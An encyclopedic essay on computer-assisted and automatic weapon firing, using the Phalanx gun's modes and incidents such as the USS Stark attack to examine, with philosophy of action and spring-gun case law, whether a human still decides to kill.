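# Computer-assisted and automatic firing, and whether a human still decides to kill

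## The steps from detecting a target to firing, and which of them computers perform

In computer-assisted firing, a computer does some of the work between detecting a target and shooting at it. In automatic firing, the computer does all of it once a person has switched the weapon on. Armed forces routinely use both. Fire-control computers aim guns and time their shots, and in recent wars software has proposed targets for officers to approve. Some weapons, such as the Phalanx gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can fire without a command for each shot.

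Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether a human still decides to kill when a weapon works in these ways. They disagree about two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the killing is some person's act. The second is whether it is the kind of act that killing ought to require, which on some views means a decision about this particular target by someone who could have held fire. The answers can differ, as when a man poisons a village well. Few would hesitate to say he killed the people who die from drinking the water, but he made no decision about any one of them. Both questions concern agency, which means the capacity to act intentionally and for reasons, and also the exercise of that capacity in a particular act.

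### The engagement sequence

An attack on a single target has roughly seven steps. A person or machine must detect an object, track its course and speed, identify it as hostile or harmless, and select it from the objects in view as the one to attack. The remaining steps are deciding whether to use force, firing, and assessing whether the shot hit and whether another should follow. In practice the steps overlap, and a crew may re-identify an object it has been tracking for some time.

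The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2016), sorts most of these steps into two "critical functions": selecting, which covers searching, detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing, and attacking, which covers the use of force. The list leaves out deciding. This is accurate for a weapon that fires by itself, because nothing separate happens between selecting and attacking, so if anyone decided to fire, they did so at some other point.

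The sequence is also only part of a longer process. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. A pilot who bombs a building on a target list is carrying out a choice that planners may have made days before. Decisions to kill were spread over many people before computers were involved, so it would be a mistake to compare automatic weapons with one soldier who sees, judges and shoots alone.

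### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies towards a warship at dusk and does not answer the radio. The ship has a gun that can reach it.

In aimed fire by hand, people perform every step. A lookout sees the aircraft, the gun crew estimate its height and speed by eye, an officer recognises its outline and gives the order, and the gunner points the barrel ahead of the aircraft and fires. When a computer works out the aim, a human authority has still decided that force should land at that place and time, Richard Moyes argues in *Target profiles* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. He therefore groups such a gun with weapons that apply force to a "where and when", as distinct from weapons that apply it to a "what".

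A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision to use force and leaves the decision to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it may describe a situation, predict what will happen, recommend an action, or do several of these. With such a system, radar detects the aircraft, and software computes its track, compares it with known flight routes, ranks it above the other objects on the screen and recommends an attack. The officer reads the recommendation and either rejects it or orders the crew to fire. An error in the software does harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

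Fire by human consent connects the software to the gun. The computer detects, tracks and identifies an aircraft and proposes it as a target. The barrel is already following the aircraft, but the computer waits for the officer to press a button, then picks the best moment and fires. This can leave the person very little to do. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a system as "semi-autonomous" even if it finds and tracks potential targets, points them out to an operator, prioritizes selected targets and times the shot, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select individual targets or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not.

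In the last arrangement, automatic fire, the officer switches the weapon to automatic mode beforehand, perhaps when the ship enters dangerous waters. The gun fires when the aircraft comes within range at a speed and on a heading that match the settings. The officer may be watching and may be able to stop the gun.

| Step | Aimed fire by hand | Decision support | Fire by human consent | Automatic fire |
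|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Lookout | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| Track | Gun crew, by eye | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Officer | Computer suggests, officer judges | Computer suggests, officer may check | Computer, from preset conditions |
| Select | Officer | Computer ranks, officer chooses | Computer proposes, officer accepts or refuses | Computer |
| Decide | Officer | Officer | Officer, by consenting | No separate step; the officer activated the weapon earlier |
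| Fire | Gunner | Gunner, on the officer's order | Computer, after consent | Computer |
| Assess | Lookout and officer | Officer, with radar | Computer and officer | Computer, perhaps with an officer watching |

The same equipment can be used in more than one of these ways. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently, using the same launcher and missile. Whether a person makes a decision about a given aircraft therefore depends on the mode and the crew's orders, and inspecting the hardware will not reveal it.

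Militaries hand over the last steps to computers mostly for reach, persistence and speed. A person may be too slow to stop one fast missile, or may face too many at once. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, allowed weapons to fire automatically under human supervision for the local defence of crewed bases, vehicles and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It did not allow these weapons to select people as targets.

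### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often classify them by a person's position relative to the "loop", meaning the engagement sequence. A person is in the loop when the sequence halts until they act, as it does for the officer under decision support and fire by consent. A person is on the loop when they watch a sequence that will run to the end unless they stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, as with a buried mine.

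The labels give a position but don't measure how well anyone decided. In its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC warns that when one program merges many steps of analysis that people used to carry out separately, the user may only be able to approve or reject a finished plan, and so become a human "rubber stamp". The danger grows when there is less time to decide, and Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut some searches for targets from hours to minutes, and others from minutes to seconds.

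An officer in the loop on the ship might have four seconds to decide whether to press a consent button, based on a single red symbol on a screen. Another officer, outside the loop, might have spent the afternoon with the flight schedules, confirmed that the airspace was closed to civilian traffic and set narrow limits on what the gun could engage before switching it to automatic. It seems clear that the second officer gave more thought to what the gun might hit. Being in the loop still matters for a narrower reason, which is that it gives the first officer at least a chance to refuse a particular shot, and the second may never get that chance.

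### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and the American directive both define it in nearly these words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report a UN expert group adopted in September 2026 also contains a characterisation. The ICRC does not count autonomy in other functions, so a missile that navigates by itself to a target that a person has fixed falls outside the definition. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet it. Landmines qualify, and so, when they fire automatically, do close-in weapon systems, which are short-range defensive guns and missiles such as the Phalanx.

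To "select" a target here means only that sensor readings have met a set of conditions, called the target profile. These conditions may concern speed, heading, shape, heat, sound or weight. Moyes uses the mine as an example. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when something presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. It is meant for soldiers, but a farmer or a sheep is also heavy enough to set it off. Most people on foot will not set off an anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms, but it will still destroy a bus.

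The things that match an autonomous weapon's target profile are never exactly the things it is meant to hit, though the size of the difference varies greatly between weapons. On the warship, for example, the speed and heading conditions that fit an attacking aircraft might also fit a lost one. A weapon with a very strict profile will miss some of the targets that its users want it to hit. A looser profile includes more of those targets but also more of everything else, so a commander must control the surroundings instead, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians.

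The designer and the officer express what they intend to hit as a profile, a description of the target, and the weapon fires at whatever matches it. Moyes calls this applying force to a "what", because no commander has set where or when the weapon will fire.

### How old automatic fire is

Computers aimed guns long before they chose targets. Early in the twentieth century, navies installed mechanical computers that calculated where to aim a gun to hit a moving ship. By the Second World War, radar could supply the target's position, so guns could follow an aeroplane that their crews could not see. The Phalanx, which can fire automatically, entered service in 1980. Mines, which the ICRC describes as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, are older than any of these. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and early ones relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues,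 *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Developers now increasingly train them on data, so a system may label an object a missile because it resembles the missiles in its training examples, and its users may find it hard to learn why. Automatic fire came decades before modern AI. Machine learning has widened the range of things that software can be set to recognise, but the question of who decided to fire already arises with a gun that shoots at anything meeting a few conditions of speed and heading.

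### Two decisions that automatic fire pulls apart

When a gunner shoots by hand, the decisions to use the weapon and to fire at a particular aircraft come close together, and the same person often makes both. Automatic fire separates them. The activation decision is the human decision to switch a weapon into a mode in which it may fire by itself. The firing decision is the decision to fire at a particular object at a particular time. With fire by consent, a person still makes all or most of the firing decision, though the computer may choose the exact instant. With automatic fire, a person makes the activation decision, but it is not obvious that anyone makes a firing decision.

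The ICRC's own statements show that the result is hard to describe. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison explains that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. But in its 2026 paper, the ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to carry out the attack. It adds that each strike on a specific person or object is an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

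The two statements are consistent if they concern different decisions. Davison is describing what sets off a particular shot, and the 2026 paper places the human decision at activation. The paper's main argument for placing it there is legal: the law requires human beings to assess an attack, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before they activate it. The person who activates the weapon therefore has a heavy duty to foresee every strike it might make while it is on. This does not show that the person chose any of those strikes, and the paper concedes that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger one. So if the killing is to count as a human act, the decision to activate the weapon must make it one. Whether that decision is enough depends on what it means to act, which is open to argument. Someone might accept that it is enough and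 still hold that killing calls for a human decision to fire.

Supervision makes it harder to divide the steps between people and computers. An officer who watches an automatic gun with a hand near the stop control has not ordered the shot, but could have prevented it. The officer's ability to prevent it depends on what the officer can see and how many seconds remain before the gun fires.

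## How the Phalanx gun system fires, and what its crew decides

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled, 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer. Warships carry it as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that get past the ship's longer-range weapons. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water. Nobody dies when it works as intended against a missile, but it can kill if its target has a crew, or if its shells or the wreckage hit someone else.

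### From first detection to ceasing fire

A search radar inside the white dome above the gun sweeps the air around the ship. It measures the distance, direction, height, speed and heading of each object it detects, and the computer compares them with a target profile. Descriptions of the system usually give three main conditions for a match. The object must be approaching the ship. It must be able to hit the ship, so if it is not heading straight in, the computer works out whether it could still turn in time. Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits the designers set.

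A missile meets all three conditions, but a friendly fighter returning low and fast might too, even if its course would take it past the ship. An operator can exclude helicopters and light aircraft by raising the minimum speed, but this also excludes a slow drone carrying a bomb.

Armed forces partly solve this problem with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers it. Writers on the Phalanx often claim that the gun does not use IFF. Mellen (2000), in the US Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2*, mentions an IFF component in another ship-defence system, the Mk 23, but none in the Phalanx, and lists the ship's IFF equipment as a separate system. This omission fits the claim but is weak evidence for it. Any lack of IFF in the gun may also matter less on newer ships. According to the Federation of American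 Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a later version allows the ship's command system to control the gun's mode and the rules it follows. A command system could in principle take IFF replies into account.

Once an object has met the conditions, the mount turns towards it. At about 8 kilometres, a tracking radar takes over from the search radar. It covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures position far more precisely. The computer tracks the object until the chance of a hit is near its highest, usually at about 2 kilometres. The gun then fires 50 or 75 rounds a second, depending on the version, either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100.

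The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target. The computer measures how far the shells are passing from the target and corrects the aim, much as a gunner with tracer ammunition does by eye. After firing, the computer assesses whether the target is still a threat, and the gun either fires again or stops.

### What the operator does in each mode

Mellen describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat, engages it and assesses whether the gun has destroyed it, without a command from anyone. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then displays a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires the gun. The name "manual" is misleading, because the operator neither finds the target nor aims the gun. The operator's role is much closer to consenting to fire than to doing a gunner's work. The gun also has a manual override,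 which lets the operator make it disengage a target, and a standby setting, in which it will not fire.

The operator works from a panel near the gun or in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship's weapons. Operators of the early versions had to rely on what the radars detected. According to the gun's maker, RTX, a later version, Block 1B, has an infrared sensor and control stations that let operators see and identify a target before firing at it. The Navy introduced this version mainly to defend against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. Operators have time to look at such targets, since a motorboat travelling at 40 knots takes more than a minute and a half to cover 2 kilometres.

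On some ships, officers can also choose a mode for several weapons together. A network that Mellen calls the Ship Self-Defense System connects the Phalanx with missiles, jammers and decoys. As a decision-support system, it can recommend when to engage and with what. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons and launches the decoys itself. An officer who selects that mode has therefore made an activation decision for much of the ship's armament.

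### How much time the crew has

Mellen puts the speed of slower anti-ship missiles at Mach 0.9 and faster ones above Mach 2, or roughly 300 and 700 metres a second near the sea's surface. Less than a minute passes between detecting such a missile and engaging it. FAS lists the gun's range as classified, and the distances of 8 and 2 kilometres are approximate but good enough for a rough calculation.

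| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking before the gun fires, from 8 km to 2 km | 20 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| From opening fire at 2 km to impact | about 7 seconds | about 3 seconds |
| Time to impact if an operator takes 2 seconds to respond | about 5 seconds | under 1 second |
| Distance of the missile when the operator fires | 1.4 km | 600 m |

The last two rows assume that in manual mode the recommendation comes when the gun would otherwise have opened fire. Any time the operator then spends thinking leaves less of the final few seconds for firing. A better search radar would not add to that time, because the gun's range limits it. Its shells leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second. If it fires at the slower missile from 2 kilometres, the first shells reach the missile about a second and a half later, when it is about 1.6 kilometres from the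 ship. Published figures put the gun's effective range at about 1.5 kilometres, so firing much earlier would mostly waste ammunition.

Firing late is dangerous even if the shells hit. In February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim fired its Phalanx at a target drone in an exercise off the American east coast. The gun destroyed the drone at close range, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. The gun had hit the target its crew intended. The instructor was in danger because the people who planned the exercise had decided to let a live drone fly close to a ship with people aboard.

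Operators in manual mode can prepare during the 20 seconds of tracking. They might decide in advance to fire as soon as the signal appears unless something looks wrong, which leaves very little to decide at that point. Operators have more time to use the override if the gun mistakenly engages a friendly aircraft, because aircraft usually fly more slowly than missiles. At 150 metres a second, an aircraft takes 40 seconds to get from 8 kilometres to 2. An operator who knows that a friendly aircraft is nearby has a fair chance of stopping the gun, but one who has only the radar track may see no reason to stop it.

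Officers have more time when they fight at longer range. Mellen imagines a tactical action officer, who controls the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, following an unknown aircraft for several minutes at two in the morning. The aircraft's radar stops searching and fixes on a single target, which indicates the aircraft is about to launch a missile. The officer judges it hostile under the rules of engagement, chooses a missile and authorises the launch. Nobody could reason through all of this in the few seconds before a Phalanx fires, so the crew must do any such thinking before the gun starts tracking.

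### The gun that did not fire: USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, evidently by mistake. The ship's Phalanx did not fire, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with many passages blacked out.

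Sharp found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack. Neither the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, nor the senior fire-control technician on watch switched it to its manual mode for use against aircraft and missiles. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 pm, some 19 minutes before the first missile hit, with the technician's permission but without telling Moncrief.

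The ship's radar had picked up the fighter at about 8.58. Moncrief assumed it would fly past. At 9.03 a petty officer asked to radio a warning to the pilot, and Moncrief told him to wait. When the fighter turned towards the ship at 9.05, nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The pilot launched the first missile at about 9.07, and it struck at 9.09.

Accounts differ on which mode the gun was in. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he was keeping it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that the gun should have given an alarm even in manual mode. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, the gun was off until the crew put it on standby at 9.08.

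Sharp's version seems the most reliable, because his team cross-examined all the participants and the Naval Institute article treats the Navy's inquiry as more authoritative than a congressional committee's parallel one. Standby would also explain why the operators' panels showed no recommendation to fire. It may not explain the missing alarm, because according to the article the gun's radar searches even on standby. The article raises the possibility that the missiles came in along the edge of a blind zone. Sharp also found that the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire.

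The gun had also intermittently failed a test, a fault that investigators later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired or calibrated it since 22 March, and some of them wrongly believed that they could do so only in areas approved for gunnery. Brindel knew about the failed tests but did not report them to his superiors, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would still work in an emergency setting. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that he later blamed faulty radars and electronics for the disaster. Sharp disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the ship's combat system could have defended it without taking the first hit "if properly employed".

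An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel's claimed choice of manual mode for the gun. Friendly aircraft were common in the area, the Navy wanted no diplomatic incidents, and a gun on automatic would have been more likely to shoot one down. The Naval Institute article argues that Moncrief should have switched to automatic when the fighter turned towards the ship. Both can be right, because manual mode suited an evening of routine flights and automatic would have suited the last four minutes.

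There were warning signs well before the launch. According to the Naval Institute article, the fighter's radar had locked on to the Stark for several seconds at 9.02, much the same sign that prompts Mellen's imaginary officer to act. Three days earlier, another American ship, the USS Coontz, had met an Iraqi fighter in the same waters. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the fighter, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

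Nobody on the Stark decided to activate the gun, and lack of time does not explain why. The crew had the fighter on radar for about 11 minutes before the first hit, and the missile took about two minutes to fly the roughly 42 kilometres to the ship. Someone needed to take the gun off standby while the evidence was still ambiguous and accept the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. But Moncrief thought the ship was at a lower state of readiness than Brindel did, and the gun's operator was out of the room. It is hard to find anyone in the published findings who chose to leave the gun on standby as the fighter approached.

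### Shots at the wrong thing

In the other incidents the gun fired, and a different human decision was at fault or missing in each. In October 1989, the USS El Paso was practising against a target drone off the American east coast. Its Phalanx hit the drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea. Shells struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing one officer and injuring a petty officer.

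People had decided to hold the exercise and ready the gun to engage the drone, but nobody appears to have decided to fire the second burst. The falling drone presumably still met the target profile because it was fast, close and coming nearer. The shells hit the Iwo Jima and killed an officer, though neither the ship nor the officer had matched any profile. A stricter test for whether a target is still a threat might have prevented the second burst. The people running the exercise were responsible for keeping other ships out of the line of fire, which would have prevented the death whatever the computer did.

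On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two missiles. In response, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives a radar a false target. The Phalanx on the USS Jarrett, a few kilometres away, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the Iraqi missiles.

In the usual account, the Jarrett's gun was in "automatic target-acquisition mode". If this means that the gun fired fully automatically, the important human decisions were one crew's decision to activate it and another crew's decision to launch chaff, and neither crew chose the chaff as a target. Each decision was a reasonable response to an incoming missile, and only the combination was dangerous. Strictly, though, the phrase describes how the gun found its target, which a Phalanx also does by itself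 in manual mode. It therefore does not rule out that an operator fired after a mistaken recommendation.

A person gave the order to fire in June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The gun either locked on to the aircraft from the start or found the target first and followed the tow cable up to the aircraft. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire too early, before the aircraft was clear of the area the gun could engage.

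The officer decided to fire at the towed target, but the gun fired at something else. When a computer does the tracking, a person can choose when to fire without controlling which of two nearby objects the gun aims at. Putting a human at the trigger therefore doesn't ensure that a human has chosen what the gun hits.

The Phalanx has also fired by accident. In May 1994, sailors on the USS Lake Erie, berthed at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, were testing the gun's firing circuit during routine maintenance. Two live rounds had remained in the ammunition feed, and the gun fired them, probably into undeveloped hills inland. Nobody reported an injury. Navy investigators found that the crew had not properly done the inspections that should come before and after firing. The sailors chose to run the test, but they did not know that it could fire a live round.

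### A success in 2024, and the version on land

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a cruise missile towards the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. It came within about a mile of the ship before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. RTX says the missile was within seconds of hitting a ship with more than 300 sailors aboard. It also says this was the gun's first engagement at sea, which is true only if the burst from the Jarrett is not counted.

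RTX does not say which mode the gun was in, so it is unclear whether a person decided to fire at the missile or only to make the gun ready. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last mile in five or six seconds, which might give an operator who was already waiting for the signal enough time to fire. Either way, somebody on the Gravely had taken the gun off standby in time, which nobody on the Stark did.

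The US Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, lists this among the roles for which the Navy adapted the gun. The land version began protecting bases in Iraq in 2005. By the manufacturer's own count, these guns had defeated 105 attacks by 2008, most of them by mortar. They also protected Kabul airport during the American withdrawal in 2021.

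The targets on land have no one aboard, so the main danger is to people on the ground. At sea, a shell that misses will usually fall into water, but around Baghdad it could fall on a house. The land version therefore fires explosive shells that self-destruct if they miss. The designers removed much of this danger, which an operator would have no time to consider once a mortar bomb was in the air.

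### The decisions people make before the gun fires

Even in automatic mode, the gun fires only after many people have made decisions. In roughly the order in which they come, they are these:

1. Designers choose the conditions in the target profile, the test for whether a target is still a threat, and the limits within which an operator may adjust the settings. They also choose what kind of shell the gun fires and whether it will use information from other systems, such as IFF.
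2. Navies and armies decide where to install the gun and how to train the people who operate it.
3. Commanders decide where to send the ship and what rules of engagement it will follow. In an exercise, they also decide how close other ships, towing aircraft and drones may come.
4. The captain and the maintenance crew decide whether the gun is fit for use, when to calibrate it and whether to report a fault. The crew must also make sure that it is unloaded before they test the firing circuit.
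5. The captain sets the ship's state of readiness and decides who will stand watch. Others decide whether an operator may leave the panel.
6. The operator, or an officer giving orders to the operator, sets the minimum and maximum speeds.
7. The officers on watch judge what an approaching object might be, whether to warn it and whether to turn the ship so that the gun has a clear field of fire. They may also launch chaff, which can affect the guns of other ships nearby.
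8. Someone decides whether the gun should be on standby, in manual mode or in automatic mode. Choosing automatic is the activation decision.
9. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire when the recommendation appears. An officer may have ordered the operator in advance to do so.
10. In automatic mode, the operator can use the override to stop an engagement. An operator who is watching and understands what is happening may decide to let the gun fire, but the gun will also fire if the operator has not noticed the target.

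## When a death caused by an automatic weapon is a person's own act

An officer who puts a Phalanx into automatic mode moves a switch, and may do nothing else before the gun shoots down an aircraft and kills its pilot. The officer plainly switched the gun on, but saying that the officer also killed the pilot, and did so intentionally, implies that an act can extend well beyond the movement that began it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly using everyday examples such as pumps, light switches and spilt coffee.

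### One act with several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man working a hand pump to fill the tank of a house with water he knows someone else has poisoned. She counts moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there as four descriptions of one act. An act can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. For Anscombe, it is intentional under a description when the question "why?" applies to it. The question applies to the man's pumping, and he can answer it by giving his reason. His arm also throws a moving shadow, but if someone asks why he is doing that, he may answer that he hadn't noticed, in which case the question doesn't apply.

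Davidson (2001) turns the idea into a test of agency in a 1971 essay collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He argues that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose a man empties a cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea. Spilling the coffee is his act because he meant to empty the cup, even though he did not mean to spill coffee. If somebody jogs his hand and the coffee spills, the spill is not his act. Likewise, if an officer torpedoes and sinks the Bismarck, thinking it is the Tirpitz, sinking the Bismarck is the officer's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers agree with Davidson that action and intention are connected in some such way.

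When people do something, we describe them as also having done what it causes. If a man moves his finger to flick a switch, and the light alerts a prowler, we say that he turned on the light and alerted the prowler, even if he had no idea the prowler was there. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch or squeeze the description of what someone did. Davidson notes that it applies only to agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but we don't say that the bat did. The agent must also have done something intentionally. An officer who presses a button to call for tea, and fires a torpedo by mistake, has sunk the ship it hits because he meant to press the button. He hasn't sunk the ship if a wave threw him against the button.

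Davidson does not think these longer descriptions refer to further acts. A queen who pours poison into the king's ear kills him by moving her hand, and once she has moved it, she has nothing left to do. By the same reasoning, the officer's killing of the pilot is the same act as moving the switch, described by what it caused. Awkwardly, this means the act of killing may be over before the pilot has taken off. Davidson recognised a puzzle about when a killing takes place and later changed his mind about the solution. The result seems less odd if an act can gain a description after it has happened, as a president's birth does when that person takes office decades later.

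The accordion effect can link a death to acts far removed from it, and Davidson sets no clear limit on how far. An electrician who connected the gun to the ship's power supply also did something that led to the pilot's death. So it is easy to say that the death resulted from somebody's act, but harder to show that somebody killed the pilot intentionally.

### Guiding an act, and intending it now or later

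In *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt (1978) holds that people act when they guide their movements, so he looks at what a person is doing during a movement rather than at what caused it. His best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. The driver is still in charge of the car because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively" (Frankfurt, quoted in a paper by Carter on the theory). Carter contrasts this with the pupil of an eye widening as the light fades. That movement has a purpose, but it is not the person's act because the person does not guide it.

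Alfred Mele and other philosophers also distinguish distal intentions, which are intentions to do something later, from proximal intentions, which are intentions to do it now. Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something later settles, for the time being, whether to do it. The person stops deliberating and makes other plans around it, but leaves many details open. Elisabeth Pacherie's *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008) describes how those details get filled in. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the person perceives, and what Pacherie calls a motor intention then controls the fine movements.

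A gunner firing by hand might have all of these. Last night he intended to defend the ship today, now he sees an aircraft and means to fire at it, and his hands keep the barrel on it. An officer who switches a gun to automatic has a proximal intention to move the switch and a distal intention that the gun should destroy any attacker, but nobody forms a proximal intention to fire. The computer fits the plan to the situation by comparing radar readings with the target profile, and steers the barrel.

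### The argument that automatic fire removes agency

Someone who thinks that this missing intention matters could argue as follows:

1. To kill intentionally, a person must decide, at the time, to fire at that target.
2. In automatic mode, nobody decides at the time to fire at that target.
3. So when a weapon kills in automatic mode, nobody kills intentionally.

The argument is valid, and premise 2 is true of most automatic fire. A possible exception is an operator who watches a target approach and chooses not to stop the gun. The argument therefore depends on premise 1. That premise requires a decision about a particular target at the moment of firing, but people killed each other without such decisions long before there were computers.

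| Case | What someone settles beforehand | Does anyone decide when it fires? | Has anyone picked out the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time bomb under a rival's car | Victim, place and time | No | Yes |
| Soldier firing by drilled reflex | How to respond to an armed enemy | The soldier means to fire but does not deliberate | Yes |
| Spring gun | Place, and what sets it off | No | No |
| Landmine | Place, and what sets it off | No | No |
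| Sentry with a standing order | Where the line is, and that anyone who crosses it is to die | Yes, the sentry | The sentry has; the commander has not |
| Automatic gun | Target profile, and when the gun is active | Usually not | No |

A man hides a bomb under his rival's car, sets it for eight in the morning and goes to bed. He is asleep when it kills his rival, but he has still killed intentionally. That would be true even if he woke at half past seven, regretted it and could not get there in time. The decision to kill therefore need not come at the moment of the killing. A defender of the argument could accept this and require only that someone decide, at some time, about that target. The officer with the automatic gun never made such a decision, whereas the bomber made his the night before.

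Soldiers practise clearing houses until they shoot an armed enemy without stopping to think. A soldier who does this hasn't deliberated, yet he can answer Anscombe's question by saying that the man had a rifle. He also guides the shot in Frankfurt's sense if he would have held fire on seeing empty hands. It would be strange to deny that he killed intentionally. But if a loud bang makes his finger clench on the trigger, he resembles the officer whom the wave threw against the button. Premise 1 is plausible only if "deciding" means no more than intending.

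### Traps, and a sentry who could refuse

A spring gun is a loaded gun that fires when someone disturbs a wire or opens a door. In 1967 an Iowa farmer, Edward Briney, set up a shotgun this way inside an empty farmhouse that thieves kept breaking into. He meant to aim it at an intruder's stomach, but his wife, Bertha, suggested the legs. When Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the bedroom door, the blast tore away much of his leg. Although the Brineys lived several miles away, the Iowa Supreme Court held them liable for battery, which requires intention, in Katko v. Briney (1971). Katko received $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages.

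According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Katko v. Briney*, a summary for law students, Briney said he "did not intend to injure anyone". This is hard to believe, because he had chosen which part of the body to hit. He may well have hoped nobody would open the door, but people can hope a condition never occurs and still firmly intend what will happen if it does. Most officers who switch a gun to automatic are probably in this position.

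Casebriefs, another such summary, explains the ruling by the principle that owners may not do with a mechanical device what they could not do in person. American courts had long judged spring-gun shootings by what the owner could lawfully have done in person, whether the owner won or lost. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, found the courts almost unanimous that an owner was not liable if a spring gun shot a felon whom the owner, if present, could lawfully have shot.

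Bohlen and Burns recount Ilott v. Wilkes, an English case of 1820 in which a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood accidentally stepped on a wire and set one off. Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that because the man had been warned, firing the gun was his own act and not that of whoever had placed it there. Bohlen and Burns call this a fallacy, arguing that a trespasser who knowingly runs a risk hopes to escape injury and has not consented to it.

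On Davidson's account, Holroyd was partly right. The trespasser was walking intentionally and his step fired the gun, so he fired it, though not intentionally. But the owner can still have shot him, because two people can each help bring about the same event. The same reasoning applies to the ICRC's remark that the victim of an autonomous weapon triggers the strike. A pilot may set off a gun by flying towards it, and the officer who activated the gun may still have killed the pilot.

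A landmine puts the person at an even greater distance from the death. Suppose a soldier lays mines across a path on Monday and dies in an ambush on Tuesday. On Friday, one of the mines kills a member of an enemy patrol walking down the path. The soldier can't decide or guide anything by then, but nobody would call the patrol member's death an accident. The soldier meant the mines to kill somebody like this, and the death happened in the way he intended.

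Suppose a commander orders a sentry to shoot anyone who crosses a line, and when a man crosses it, the sentry takes aim and shoots him. This case seems at first to support premise 1, because the sentry decides at the time to fire at that target. Now suppose the commander replaces the sentry with an automatic gun, and another man crosses. If only the person who makes the firing decision can kill intentionally, nobody has killed this second man intentionally, though the commander wanted the same thing both times.

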